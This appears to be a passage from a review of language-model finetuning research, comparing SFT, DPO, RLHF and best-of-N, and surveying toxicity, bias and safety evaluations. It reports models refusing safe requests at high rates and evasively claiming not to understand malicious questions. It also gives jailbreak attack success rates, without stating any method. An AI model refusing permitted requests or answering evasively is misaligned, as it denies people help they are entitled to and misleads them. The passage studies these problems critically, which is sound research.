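OpenAI's 2022 comparison left open whether its labelers would have helped more by writing demonstrations than by ranking answers. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, tested a small-scale version of this question. They fixed the total number of training examples at between 100 and 20,000, then made all, three-quarters, half, a quarter or none of them demonstrations and the rest preference pairs. They trained each model first on the demonstrations with SFT and then on the pairs with DPO. The study covers more than 1,000 runs, mainly on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, with each task trained and tested separately.

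| Task | Demonstrations | Preference pairs | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | Reddit users' summaries | People's choices between summaries | Win rate against a reference, judged by GPT-4o |
| Helpfulness | The highest-rated answer to each prompt | The highest- and lowest-rated answers | Win rate against a reference, judged by GPT-4o |
| Precise instructions | Synthetic answers | Synthetic pairs | Instructions followed, checked by a program |
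| Grade-school math | GPT-4o's correct solutions | A small Llama model's solutions, scored by GPT-4o | Correct final answers |

With fewer than 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. As the number of examples grew, the best mix included a larger share of preference pairs, often about three for every demonstration. On summarization, helpfulness and math, 5,000 examples, 25% of them demonstrations, did about as well as 20,000 examples, 75% of them demonstrations. On math, however, even the best mix was only modestly better than demonstrations alone.

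The helpfulness task allows an unusually clean comparison because the demonstrations and preference pairs came from the same pool of prompts and rated answers. Each demonstration was the best-rated answer to its prompt, and each pair combined that answer with the worst-rated one. The pairs therefore added only an example of what to avoid, which helped at larger budgets. Even the demonstrations reflect human judgment, however, because people had to rate the answers before the researchers could pick the best.

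Training on preference pairs alone worked poorly, especially for math. The smallest models improved little or not at all on any task. At 8 billion parameters, summarization and instruction following eventually improved with more pairs, but math improved only modestly. Training on demonstrations first, using less than 10% of the budget, raised math performance by 15–20%.

Raghavendra and colleagues read 50 of the math answers to find out why. In one problem, a pair of boots costs $5 more than two pairs of heels combined. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other costs twice that, so the boots cost $104. The base model answered $200 without any reasoning. After training on 10,000 preference pairs, it wrote out numbered steps but repeated the same meaningless sum. After training on 1,000 demonstrations, it worked through the problem properly but subtracted the $5 instead of adding it. The model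 trained on 1,000 demonstrations and 9,000 preference pairs got the right answer.

A single problem is weak evidence, but this one fits their explanation. DPO penalizes a model for moving away from its reference model, and a base model rarely reasons step by step. Finetuning on a few demonstrations makes step-by-step reasoning normal for the reference model, so the penalty no longer discourages it. Weakening the penalty on the base model also helped slightly. In a summary of the research, Raghavendra adds that preference data give a weaker signal per example, which a model uses more efficiently if it can use the signal to improve accuracy instead of style.

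These results are based on equal costs for a demonstration and a comparison. Generating the math data with GPT-4o cost about 0.23 cents per demonstration and 0.11 cents per comparison. Published estimates for human annotators are $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per comparison. Under most of the cost ratios that Raghavendra and colleagues simulated, it was better to buy some demonstrations first and spend the rest of the budget on comparisons. Demonstrations were the better purchase only when the budget was small or they were much cheaper than comparisons.

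However, the budget didn't include the 1,000 demonstrations used to finetune the Llama model that generated the solutions in the math pairs, so even the runs with no demonstrations depended on some. GPT-4o's preferences could also explain part of DPO's advantage on helpfulness, though not on the two tasks with checkable results.

### Reward model or reinforcement learning

RLHF could beat SFT because of the reward model or because of the reinforcement learning. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, separated these two explanations by testing best-of-N sampling, which uses the reward model without reinforcement learning. An SFT model writes N answers, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The researchers set N to 16 and had GPT-4 compare each method's answers with reference answers.

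For summarization, they finetuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries and trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons. They tested the models on other Reddit posts and on news articles. For instruction following, they used models that the AlpacaFarm project had trained from the same base model. They tested these models on new instructions like those in training, on the more varied requests in AlpacaEval, and on requests with several steps, such as summarizing the history of the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance today.

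Both methods that used a reward model beat SFT on every test. Best-of-16 came first on summarization and RLHF came first on instructions, so reinforcement learning had an advantage over picking the best answer only on instructions. Performance fell by about the same amount for all three methods when moving from Reddit posts to news. RLHF was therefore better than SFT on unfamiliar material mostly because it was already better on familiar material. On the multi-step requests, however, RLHF's performance fell much less than SFT's.

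A small check with people makes the news result less certain:

| Preferred to the reference summary | RLHF | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts, GPT-4's judgment | 40% | 40% |
| Reddit posts, people's judgment | 48% | 40% |
| News articles, GPT-4's judgment | 24% | 8% |
| News articles, people's judgment | 30% | 30% |

GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model's news summaries three times as often as the SFT model's, while people rated the two models equally. Each figure covers only 25 texts, so chance could explain many of these differences. Still, the evidence that RLHF summarizes news better than SFT comes almost entirely from GPT-4's judgments. The instruction-following comparison is limited because its SFT model learned from the answers of text-davinci-003, itself an RLHF model.

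RLHF also made summaries of the same post much less varied. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and measured how much they differed in wording and meaning. They repeated the experiment with OPT models. For the largest, with 6.7 billion parameters, the average similarity in meaning between two summaries of the same post was 0.55 after SFT and 0.94 after RLHF, where 1 means identical, and the score for distinct phrases fell from 0.79 to 0.07.

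A larger KL penalty reduced both quality and variety in these experiments, although in theory it should protect variety. The reward model doesn't seem to be the only cause of the loss, because when the researchers compared summaries of different posts, RLHF reduced variety slightly, while best-of-16 kept about as much as SFT. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measured diversity after each training stage and likewise found that the effects of SFT and reward-based finetuning differ depending on the kind of diversity measured.

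A loss of diversity matters little to someone who wants one good summary. It matters more for fiction and for methods that sample many answers and keep the best, since choosing among 16 copies of the same answer gains nothing. The loss may also be specific to short texts, because Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences in diversity among the instruction-following models, though they suspect that their measures don't work well on long answers.

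### Separating accuracy from length

A win rate combines everything that a judge might like about an answer. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, scored several qualities separately. They trained copies of AlpacaFarm's SFT model on preference data with RLHF (using PPO), DPO, KTO and ORPO. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) needs only single answers marked as good or bad. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) adds a penalty on the rejected answer to the SFT loss on the preferred one. The researchers also tested best-of-16 with the reward model they had trained for PPO.

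Llama 3.1 70B compared each answer with a reference answer. The table shows how often it rated the tested model's answer at least as good as the reference. The tested models sampled their answers at a temperature of 1.

| Method | Factuality, familiar instructions | Factuality, AlpacaEval | Factuality, multi-step requests | Conciseness, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 74.0% | 60.5% | 75.8% | 48.7% |
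| PPO | 77.6% | 58.9% | 75.4% | 56.1% |
| ORPO | 77.6% | 62.1% | 81.1% | 44.1% |
| Best-of-16 | 75.6% | 62.6% | 82.9% | 33.5% |
| DPO | 76.5% | 66.2% | 85.0% | 25.6% |
| KTO | 79.7% | 66.9% | 85.8% | 31.9% |

In Janiak and colleagues' figures, PPO scored lower than SFT on factuality for both AlpacaEval and the multi-step requests, although they write that SFT generalized worst. The differences are small, so the reasonable conclusion is that RLHF with PPO didn't make this model more factual on unfamiliar requests. DPO and KTO improved factuality on those requests by about 6 to 10 points.

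Longer answers may account for part of that improvement. On AlpacaEval, the methods' factuality ranking is almost exactly the reverse of their conciseness ranking. Factuality for these tasks means accuracy and completeness, so an answer that covers more can score higher without being more accurate. This would have put PPO at a disadvantage, since its answers were the most concise. Best-of-16 also outscored PPO on unfamiliar requests with the same reward model, so a bad reward model probably doesn't fully explain PPO's scores.

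The effects on variety were small and inconsistent. On AlpacaEval, a score for differences in meaning was 0.29 after SFT, 0.30 after PPO, 0.26 after DPO and 0.20 after KTO. This agrees with the earlier finding for instruction-following models and suggests that RLHF doesn't inevitably cause the collapse seen in summarization.

The main confound is that the SFT model had less training than the others. It had seen only AlpacaFarm's demonstrations, while the other models trained for several more passes on instruction-following pairs and on safety data. Their advantage over SFT could come from the preferences or from the extra training and data. A fairer baseline would have continued SFT on the preferred answers alone. ORPO comes closest to this baseline, and it beat the original SFT model on all three factuality scores.

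### When a reward model chooses the demonstrations

SFT and RLHF are less separate than these comparisons imply, because a developer can use a reward model to choose demonstrations from a model's own answers, which is a form of rejection-sampling finetuning. The SFT loss then contains no scores or rejected answers, but the reward model's judgments still affect training because they determine which answers the model is trained on.

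Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a single answer from the starting model scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two different answers have the same score, best-of-N returns answer $y$ with probability

$$\pi^{(N)}(y) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N$$

In the earlier example with three possible answers, best-of-4 returns the harmful one only if all four samples are harmful, which has a probability of $0.3^4$, or about 0.008.

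| | Good | Mediocre | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Best-of-16 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| RLHF optimum from the earlier example | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

A model that learned to imitate the best-of-4 answers perfectly would almost never give the harmful answer, even though no example labels that answer as harmful. It would learn this from how often each answer appears in the training data.

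Best-of-N requires generating N answers for every request. *BOND* (2024) describes best-of-N distillation, which trains a model to match the distribution of best-of-N answers so that one sample is enough. Best-of-N answers score well under the reward model, and *Faster WIND* (2024) cites a proof that with a suitable N, best-of-N comes close to maximizing a win-rate objective. If answers never tie, the best of N answers outscores one fresh answer from the same model with probability $N/(N+1)$, or 94% for N = 16, because each of the $N+1$ answers is equally likely to score highest.

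*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out that one round of distillation can only bring a model up to the level of best-of-N sampling from the original model. Repeating the process improves the model further. In the formula above, raising $F$ to the fourth power twice is the same as raising it to the sixteenth, so two perfect rounds of best-of-4 give the same result as one round of best-of-16, but use eight samples per prompt instead of 16.

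SuperHF is an iterative method of this kind. Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, proposed it to test whether RLHF's success depends on the reward model or on PPO. At each step, the current model writes a batch of answers (for example, 16), the reward model selects the best, and the model takes one training step before writing the next batch. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\tilde{p} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

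where $\tilde{p}$ is the distribution of the selected answers and $\pi_0$ is the starting model. Minimizing the first term is the same as SFT on the selected answers. The second term keeps the model close to where it started, much as the KL penalty does in RLHF. SuperHF is therefore on-policy and uses preference data, but it never needs a reinforcement-learning algorithm.

On the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, SuperHF reached higher rewards than PPO and did equally well in an evaluation by GPT-4. It was also far more stable. Across 100 runs with different settings, the reward rose in 85.4% of the SuperHF runs and 15.0% of the PPO runs. These figures support the idea that PPO isn't essential, but they also mean the PPO baseline was weak. A laboratory with more experience tuning PPO might have gotten much better results.

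*Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) reports another comparison, in which researchers trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma on math problems. SFT improved on the base model whether it used the best of 16 answers, all 16, or the most common one, but a reinforcement-learning method did better than any of these. The test allowed every model several attempts and kept the best, which is what the reinforcement-learning method had trained for, so the result doesn't show which model writes the best single answer.

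### Imitating a strong model or learning from its feedback

In 2023, many developers of open models used AI feedback as a cheaper substitute for human preferences. They first finetuned a base model on answers from one language model, the teacher, and then trained it on the choices another model, the critic, made between pairs of answers. The second step appeared to bring large gains. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, noticed that the teacher was usually GPT-3.5 and the critic was usually the stronger GPT-4. The gains might have come from the switch to GPT-4, which developers could also have used as the teacher.

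The experiments used base models from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek families, with the same prompts throughout, taken from about 46,000 single exchanges in ShareGPT. One set of models received SFT on GPT-3.5's answers. A second set received SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then DPO on GPT-4's choices between answers to the other 90%. A third set received only SFT, on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with text-davinci-003's on AlpacaEval.

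Adding feedback from GPT-4 improved on SFT with GPT-3.5's answers, often by more than 10 percentage points. But SFT on GPT-4's answers alone did as well or better for every base model. When GPT-4 provided both the answers and the feedback, the feedback added little or nothing to SFT alone. Results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4.

The finding also held when the researchers replaced DPO with PPO in a smaller experiment on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral. DPO on GPT-4's feedback had raised the win rate by 14.4 points. PPO raised it by at most 3.4 points, about 20 points less than switching to GPT-4's answers did. The researchers suspect that PPO performed worse because their computing budget was limited.

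A critic's choice between two answers conveys far less of what the critic knows than an answer it writes itself. Each of GPT-4's roughly 41,000 choices in this experiment supplies at most one bit of information, so together they hold at most about 5 kilobytes. A single long answer from GPT-4 can be almost that large. If the critic can write excellent answers, asking it only to choose between worse ones leaves most of its ability unused.

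Sharma and colleagues illustrate a related problem with a simulation in which there are 100 possible answers, ranked from worst to best. A strong teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and a weak student's around the 40th. One version of the student imitates 500,000 of the teacher's answers, while another learns from 500,000 perfectly judged comparisons between its own answers. The comparisons improve the student, but imitation gives a higher average reward. This is because the student rarely produces answers as good as the teacher's, so the comparisons can rarely reinforce such answers. If the student sometimes produced answers better than the teacher's, learning from comparisons could give a higher reward than imitation.

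In the real experiments, feedback helped when two conditions held. The critic had to be stronger than the teacher, and the base model had to be good enough to benefit. The 7-billion-parameter Llama gained little from GPT-4's feedback, and the researchers wondered whether its answers were simply too poor to learn from. They therefore swapped the preference data between Llama and Mistral:

| Model trained | Win rate with Llama's answers in the pairs | Win rate with Mistral's answers in the pairs |
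|---|---|---|
| Llama, 7 billion parameters | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Preference pairs with better answers barely helped Llama, so its weakness lay mostly in the base model. Mistral did nearly as well with Llama's answers as with its own, which is mild evidence that DPO doesn't depend heavily on which model wrote the answers.

The choice of judge complicates the main result. GPT-4 judged the models trained on GPT-4's answers, and Claude judged the models trained on Claude's, so any bias toward the judge's own style would favor imitation. But the feedback models also had an advantage, because they were trained on choices the same judge had made using the same instructions. The researchers had expected this to favor feedback and were surprised that imitation still did better.

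They also warn against extending the result to human feedback. A language model can write an excellent answer as easily as it can compare two, and comparing may even take more compute because the model has to read both answers. People find comparing much easier than writing, because someone paid to write thousands of demonstrations may lack the knowledge or motivation to make each one detailed and insightful, but may still readily recognize such an answer. Human preferences can therefore contain information that the same people's demonstrations lack.

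### Preferences inherited from the teacher

GPT-4 and Claude had both been through preference training before their answers were used to train other models. Finetuning a model on those answers therefore passes on the effects of preference training, even though the new model is not trained on any preference comparisons.

According to the formula for the RLHF optimum, the teacher is its original model reweighted by reward. SFT on enough of the teacher's answers reaches its lowest loss when the student's probabilities match the teacher's, so the student ends up with the same reweighting. In the worked example, 1,000 answers from the RLHF model would include about 730 good ones, 250 mediocre ones and 20 harmful ones, compared with 200, 500 and 300 from the original model. As in DPO, the two models' probabilities determine the gaps between rewards, so someone with both sets of answers could reconstruct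 those gaps from the demonstrations alone. A real student is usually trained on only one answer per prompt, too few for this calculation, but it can copy the reweighted behavior without it.

Most of the experiments above used demonstrations that carry preferences in some form:

| Experiment | Source of the SFT answers | Preferences already in them |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues, summarization | Reddit users | None from preference training |
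| Raghavendra and colleagues, summarization | Reddit users | None from preference training |
| Raghavendra and colleagues, helpfulness | Best-rated answers in a dataset | The ratings |
| Raghavendra and colleagues, math | GPT-4o | GPT-4o's own preference training |
| Kirk and colleagues, Janiak and colleagues, instructions | Text-davinci-003 | RLHF |
| Mukobi and colleagues, SuperHF | The model itself | The reward model's choices |
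| Sharma and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Claude | Each teacher's preference training |

When SFT on GPT-4's answers matches a model trained on feedback, it shows that a developer can skip preference training if another company has already done it, but not that a good assistant could exist without preference data. This inherited preference data also makes some of the results in favor of preference training more impressive. On instruction following, RLHF beat even an SFT model that had copied an RLHF model, so new preference data was still useful.

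Summarization is the only task here in which people wrote the demonstrations without help from a preference-trained model. Preference data improved the summaries in both studies, at least as judged by GPT-4 and GPT-4o. But the Reddit users who wrote the demonstrations weren't writing for those judges, and many were probably summarizing their posts in a hurry. Preference data might have helped less if the demonstrations had come from careful writers who had seen the judges' instructions.

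## Tests of harmful, biased and false answers

A model can give more useful answers without becoming any less harmful, and "harm" covers several problems that researchers test separately. Finetuning may lead a model to write fewer hateful or insulting passages, rely less on stereotypes, turn down more dangerous requests, or state fewer falsehoods. Progress on one of these doesn't guarantee progress on the others. (Misconduct by AI agents is a further problem with tests of its own.)

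### What the tests measure

Researchers often measure toxicity with an automatic classifier such as Perspective, which estimates the probability that a reader would find a text toxic. *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (Solaiman and Dennison, 2021) cites research showing that Perspective wrongly flags mentions of identity groups and is more likely to flag African American English. Very short or broken text also contains nothing for a classifier to flag, which may explain why the SFT version of GPT-3 looked less toxic than InstructGPT.

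Some tests of bias check whether a model recognizes it, and others check whether the model reproduces it. The distinction matters because a model may label a hateful comment correctly and still write one on request. *OPT* (2022), which describes the base model behind OPT-IML, reports separate results for hate-speech detection, awareness of stereotypes and toxic writing.

Researchers mainly measure the share of dangerous requests that a model answers. They also count needless refusals, ideally on safe requests that resemble dangerous ones. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) used 50 such requests, including "Where can I shoot a photo?" Evasive answers can also be mistaken for safe ones. They tested a chat model whose training data included public preference data from Anthropic, and it often responded to malicious requests by claiming not to understand the question.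 Their automatic scorer, trained only on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, rated helpful answers to ordinary requests as harmful.

Evasive answers can distort TruthfulQA scores too, so the benchmark's stricter measure counts only answers that are both true and informative. Wang and colleagues found that larger models stated more correct facts but hedged and refused more often, so their scores on this measure barely improved.

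### What task collections change

*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* reports that T0's developers tried to keep harmful text out of its training by excluding datasets built from forums and social media, including one from a white supremacist forum. T0++, a version trained on more datasets, still answered "yes" when asked whether the earth is flat and whether vaccines cause autism. It also completed "This man works as a" with "Architect" and "This woman works as a" with "Nanny". These examples don't show how common such answers are, because the researchers picked them to illustrate the problem.

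WinoBias tests how much gender stereotypes mislead a model when it decides which person a pronoun refers to. Every sentence has one clearly correct answer, which fits a stereotype in some sentences and contradicts it in others. On the harder of the test's two sentence types, T0 averaged 68.0% accuracy when the answer fit the stereotype and 61.9% when it did not. A version trained with a single prompt per dataset scored 73.7% and 60.5%. Varied prompts therefore cut the gap from about 13 points to about 6, but mostly by lowering accuracy on the stereotypical sentences. Sanh and colleagues published no scores for the base model, so these results don't show whether finetuning made it more or less biased.

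T0 could often recognize bias, but not reliably. The researchers asked it which of two sentences was a stereotype, wording the question in several ways. Its median accuracy across the wordings was 83.8%, but its mean was only 59.2%, so some wordings must have produced very low scores.

Iyer and colleagues measured how training on more tasks improves a model's ability to recognize toxic language and stereotypes. They finetuned the 30-billion-parameter OPT on between 16 and 1,531 tasks and scored its answers by their overlap with the correct labels. Without solved examples in the prompt, its score rose from 10.8 to 61.6 for detecting toxic language and from 41.6 to 56.8 for detecting stereotypes. With five solved examples, the gains were much smaller, from 56.4 to 66.9 for toxic language and from 78.0 to 79.9 for stereotypes. Much of the improvement therefore came from making existing abilities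 easier to elicit, as with other benchmarks. Iyer and colleagues still warn that OPT-IML can produce toxic language and reinforce stereotypes. This is unsurprising, since nothing in an example of labeling a comment as toxic discourages the model from writing such comments.

In 2023, Wang and colleagues ran ToxiGen and TruthfulQA on LLaMA models they had finetuned on different datasets. ToxiGen prompts a model to write hateful text about various groups and measures how often it does. The table shows some of the results for the models with 13 billion parameters.

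| Finetuning data | Toxic answers on ToxiGen | True and informative answers on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 82.6% | 23.6% |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 77.3% | 26.2% |
| Flan V2 | 61.4% | 33.4% |
| CoT | 43.9% | 35.5% |
| Dolly | 78.9% | 32.9% |
| Open Assistant | 5.2% | 48.6% |
| Alpaca | 58.1% | 39.8% |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 1.2% | 56.7% |
| ShareGPT | 2.5% | 60.0% |
| Flan V2, CoT, Dolly and Open Assistant | 76.9% | 32.1% |
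| TÜLU mixture | 0.1% | 41.6% |

Task collections helped a little on both tests, but the models trained on them still wrote toxic text about half the time or more. Training on Open Assistant, whose answers were written by people, worked far better, so demonstrations can make a model much less toxic without using another model's answers. Bianchi and colleagues inferred from the refusals of Guanaco, a model trained on part of Open Assistant, that the dataset probably contains some safety examples. Of the 50 Guanaco answers to malicious instructions that they checked, 24 were still unsafe.

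Training on GPT-4's answers to the Alpaca prompts instead of Davinci-003's reduced the toxic share of the student model's outputs from 58.1% to 1.2%, although both teachers had been through RLHF. The behavior a student inherits therefore depends on what the teacher's developers used preference training for. OpenAI seems to have put much more weight on refusals by the time of GPT-4.

Adding task collections to Open Assistant seems to have undone most of its reduction in toxicity. Open Assistant made up about 14% of the examples in the mixture with Flan V2, CoT and Dolly, and the model trained on that mixture was almost as toxic as the base model. But the results varied irregularly with model size. The difference was much smaller at 7 billion parameters, where the toxic share was 39.2% with Open Assistant alone and 51.8% with the mixture.

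Very low toxicity can also be a sign that a model refuses too much. Larger models trained on answers from GPT models refused to write toxic text almost every time, while ChatGPT and GPT-4 sometimes produced it. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models they trained had overfitted to refusals and would refuse anything mildly toxic. ToxiGen has no safe requests that could reveal such excessive refusals.

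### Eighty answers about values

At OpenAI, Solaiman and Dennison tested demonstrations written specifically to reduce harm. They chose eight sensitive topics, such as violence, health and injustice, and wrote down how a model should treat each. On health, it should not diagnose illnesses or prescribe treatment. They then compiled 80 questions with answers by a professional writer, each between 40 and 340 words long. Seventy questions were on broad subjects, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing. The other ten covered topics on which the model had done poorly, such as what makes a person beautiful.

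They finetuned GPT-3 models of eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and tested them on 40 new questions with three answers to each. The finetuned models had lower Perspective scores than the base models, and the difference was greatest at 175 billion parameters. Three raters per answer also found that the finetuned models' answers fit the written positions better, especially in the larger models. Only six of the 40 test questions resembled any training example, so the models were not just repeating their training data. The largest finetuned model lost little ability, scoring within 1% of the base model on 12 of 18 capability tests and within 3% on the rest.

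As a control, they finetuned other copies on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. These models' toxicity scores were between those of the base models and the values-targeted models, so good writing alone seems to help somewhat. But the control passages were not answers to questions, and the test consisted entirely of questions. Some of the advantage of the 80 answers could therefore come from showing the model how to answer questions calmly, whatever position the answers take.

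The effects on bias were less consistent. Solaiman and Dennison had the models describe people of different genders, religions and races, and looked for the most common descriptive word for each group. For white people, the largest base model's top word was "Supremacy" and the largest finetuned model's was "Canadians". But some finetuned models produced new stereotypes, such as that Jewish people are intelligent, and some of the smaller ones still connected Muslims with terrorism.

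The method can instill bad values as easily as good ones. Solaiman and Dennison say that because GPT-3's pretraining data is so broad, the method could in theory make a model support nearly any position. They also say the values they chose reflect a US point of view. The raters measured whether the answers fit those values, and people elsewhere might have preferred different values.

### How many safety demonstrations to add

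Bianchi and colleagues measured how the effect changes with the number of safety examples. They took 20,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca and added 100 to 2,000 dangerous requests with safe answers, most of which were refusals. The requests came from an Anthropic collection of attempts to provoke harmful answers. GPT-3.5 wrote the safe answers, so the refusals came from a model that had already been through preference training.

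Without added safety examples, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness scores began to fall with 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000. Results were similar for a larger LLaMA and for Falcon, a model from another developer. The safety examples did not measurably reduce usefulness. Accuracy on BoolQ was 77.2% without them and 77.1% with 2,000 of them. The win rate against Davinci-003 was 30.2% without them and 33.0% with 2,000, a difference within the margin of error.

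Refusals of safe requests that look dangerous increased with the number of safety examples. The model trained on 2,000 such examples refused more than half of the 50 test requests, though the examples made up only about 9% of its training data. Most of them paired an alarming request with a refusal, so a model could reduce its loss by learning to refuse whenever a request contained words like "kill". Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the data needed more safe requests with alarming words. A developer could supply these as ordinary demonstrations, without preference data.

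The wording of the safety examples mattered too. A model trained on questions such as "How do I break into a house?" obeyed harmful instructions more often than one trained on instructions such as "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house." An even mix of the two worked about as well as instructions alone. Even the model trained without safety examples usually disagreed when asked whether it believed a bigoted claim, but it would write an argument for the same claim when told to, so asking a model for its opinions is a poor test of what it will do.

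### Preference training on the same measures

Janiak and colleagues' 2025 experiments allow a comparison with preference training. Their preference data included about 10,800 pairs of answers to harmful requests, with one safe and one unsafe answer in each pair. The table shows how often each model answered a harmful request when it should have refused. A Llama model judged the answers, and its safety judgments matched those of human annotators 98.4% of the time.

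| Method | Requests like those in the safety data | BeaverTails requests | DataAdvisor requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| Best-of-16 | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |

BeaverTails and DataAdvisor are collections of harmful requests that the researchers kept out of training. On DataAdvisor, the SFT model answered about 90% of the requests, while the models trained with DPO and PPO answered about 2%.

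The SFT model's lack of further training matters especially here, because it had never seen a safety example, so this win for preference training is less decisive than it looks. The SFT model's results show how a model behaves when it hasn't been trained to refuse, which Bianchi and colleagues had already found with Alpaca. Janiak and colleagues concede that their set-up is unusual, but respond that ORPO showed no safety benefit even though its loss includes SFT on the preferred answers. But ORPO did help, halving the SFT model's rate on DataAdvisor.

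ORPO's results are still the best available hint of how SFT on the safe answers alone would have done. The ORPO model refused most requests like those in its training data but answered nearly half of the DataAdvisor requests. The DPO model, trained on the same pairs, answered almost none of them. Imitating safe answers may therefore generalize worse than learning from the contrast between safe and unsafe ones. But ORPO also penalizes unsafe answers, so the use of rejected answers can't by itself explain the difference. The methods also had different learning rates and other settings. KTO's 34.3% shows that training on preferences doesn't ensure good generalization.

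Best-of-16 could only choose among the SFT model's own answers. If each answer had an independent 91.3% chance of complying with a DataAdvisor request, all 16 would comply $0.913^{16}$, or about 23%, of the time. A reward model that always picked a refusal when there was one would have reduced the compliance rate to 23%, but the actual rate was 73.9%. The SFT model probably never refused some of the requests, and the reward model may also have scored some harmful answers above clumsy refusals. PPO can gradually make rare refusals more common during training, so it doesn't depend on finding one among 16 samples.

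None of the preference-trained models refused more than 5.2% of ordinary requests. These were neutral requests from instruction-following datasets, so the figure is weak evidence of how the models treat harmless requests that look dangerous. False refusals rose steeply when PPO moved the model beyond a certain distance from its starting point, and the researchers set the KL penalty to prevent this.

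In *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, Pant (2025) trained three copies of OPT-350M on Anthropic's dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Pant finetuned the first on the preferred answers, trained the second with DPO on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and used both methods in turn on the third.

| Model | Harmless answers | Helpful answers |
|---|---|---|
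| Base model | 42% | 22% |
| SFT on preferred answers | 48% | 56% |
| DPO on pairs | 36% | 46% |
| SFT, then DPO | 44% | 66% |

Here, finetuning on the preferred answers alone gave the best harmlessness score, and adding DPO improved only helpfulness. The evidence is weak. There were 50 test requests of each kind, so the gap in harmlessness between SFT and DPO is only six answers. The SFT model went through the data twice and the DPO model once, with only a small set of added parameters trained. The harmlessness figures are also doubtful, because one reward model gave each answer a single quality score and Pant counted answers above a cut-off as harmless. An incoherent but harmless answer could fall below the cut-off. OPT-350M is also far smaller than the models people normally use as assistants.

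### Training on personality statements

Safety training usually relies on examples of harmful requests, which developers have to collect and which never cover everything. In *Latent Personality Alignment*, Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) tried to do without them by training on 66 statements like those in personality questionnaires. The model is trained to agree with 45 desirable statements, such as "I choose words with care", and to disagree with 21 undesirable ones, about traits such as malice and sycophancy. These training examples are ordinary demonstrations, and none mentions a specific harm.

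Ordinary SFT on 66 such answers would probably not change much beyond how the model fills in questionnaires. Le and colleagues therefore used latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity while it learns. With $f(x_j)$ as the internal representation of statement $x_j$ and $y_j$ as the target answer, training solves

$$\min_\theta \sum_j \max_{\|\delta_j\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}_\theta\big(f(x_j) + \delta_j,\; y_j\big)$$

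The inner step finds the disturbance $\delta_j$, up to a size limit $\epsilon$, that pushes the model furthest from the target answer. The outer step then adjusts the model's parameters so that it gives the target answer despite the disturbance. The idea comes from a view of language models as mixtures of characters. On this view, ordinary finetuning makes a good character more likely, but the model can still switch to a bad one. Training under disturbance is meant to make that switch harder to cause.

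On six collections of harmful requests, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model mishandled an average of 6.9% of requests before this training and 2.6% after. The choice of traits seems to have mattered, because a version trained with the answers reversed did worse than the properly trained one. But Le and colleagues started from chat models that Meta had already put through preference training, so their result shows that a few demonstrations can strengthen existing refusals, but not whether they could produce refusals in a base model.

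Needless refusals remained a serious problem. On a hard test of safe requests that appear harmful, the model trained on personality statements refused 97.3%. Le and colleagues present this as an improvement, since a model given latent adversarial training on harmful requests refused 99.6%. They give no figure for the original chat model, which may already have refused many of these requests.

### Adversarial prompts and later finetuning

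Adversarial prompts are designed to get around a model's refusals. Bianchi and colleagues didn't test their models on such prompts and expected skilled attackers to succeed. Le and colleagues' tests of Meta's chat models show that preference training doesn't solve the problem either. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded when made directly and when made with the most effective of five automated attacks. The last column gives a score on ordinary, harmless requests, where higher is better.

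| Model | Direct requests | Most effective attack | Ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat | 3% | 40% | 78% |
| After training on personality statements | 3% | 34% | 79% |
| After adversarial training on harmful requests | 0% | 1% | 13% |
| Llama 3 chat | 17% | 27% | 99% |
| After training on personality statements | 5% | 6% | 99% |
| After adversarial training on harmful requests | 0% | 6% | 92% |

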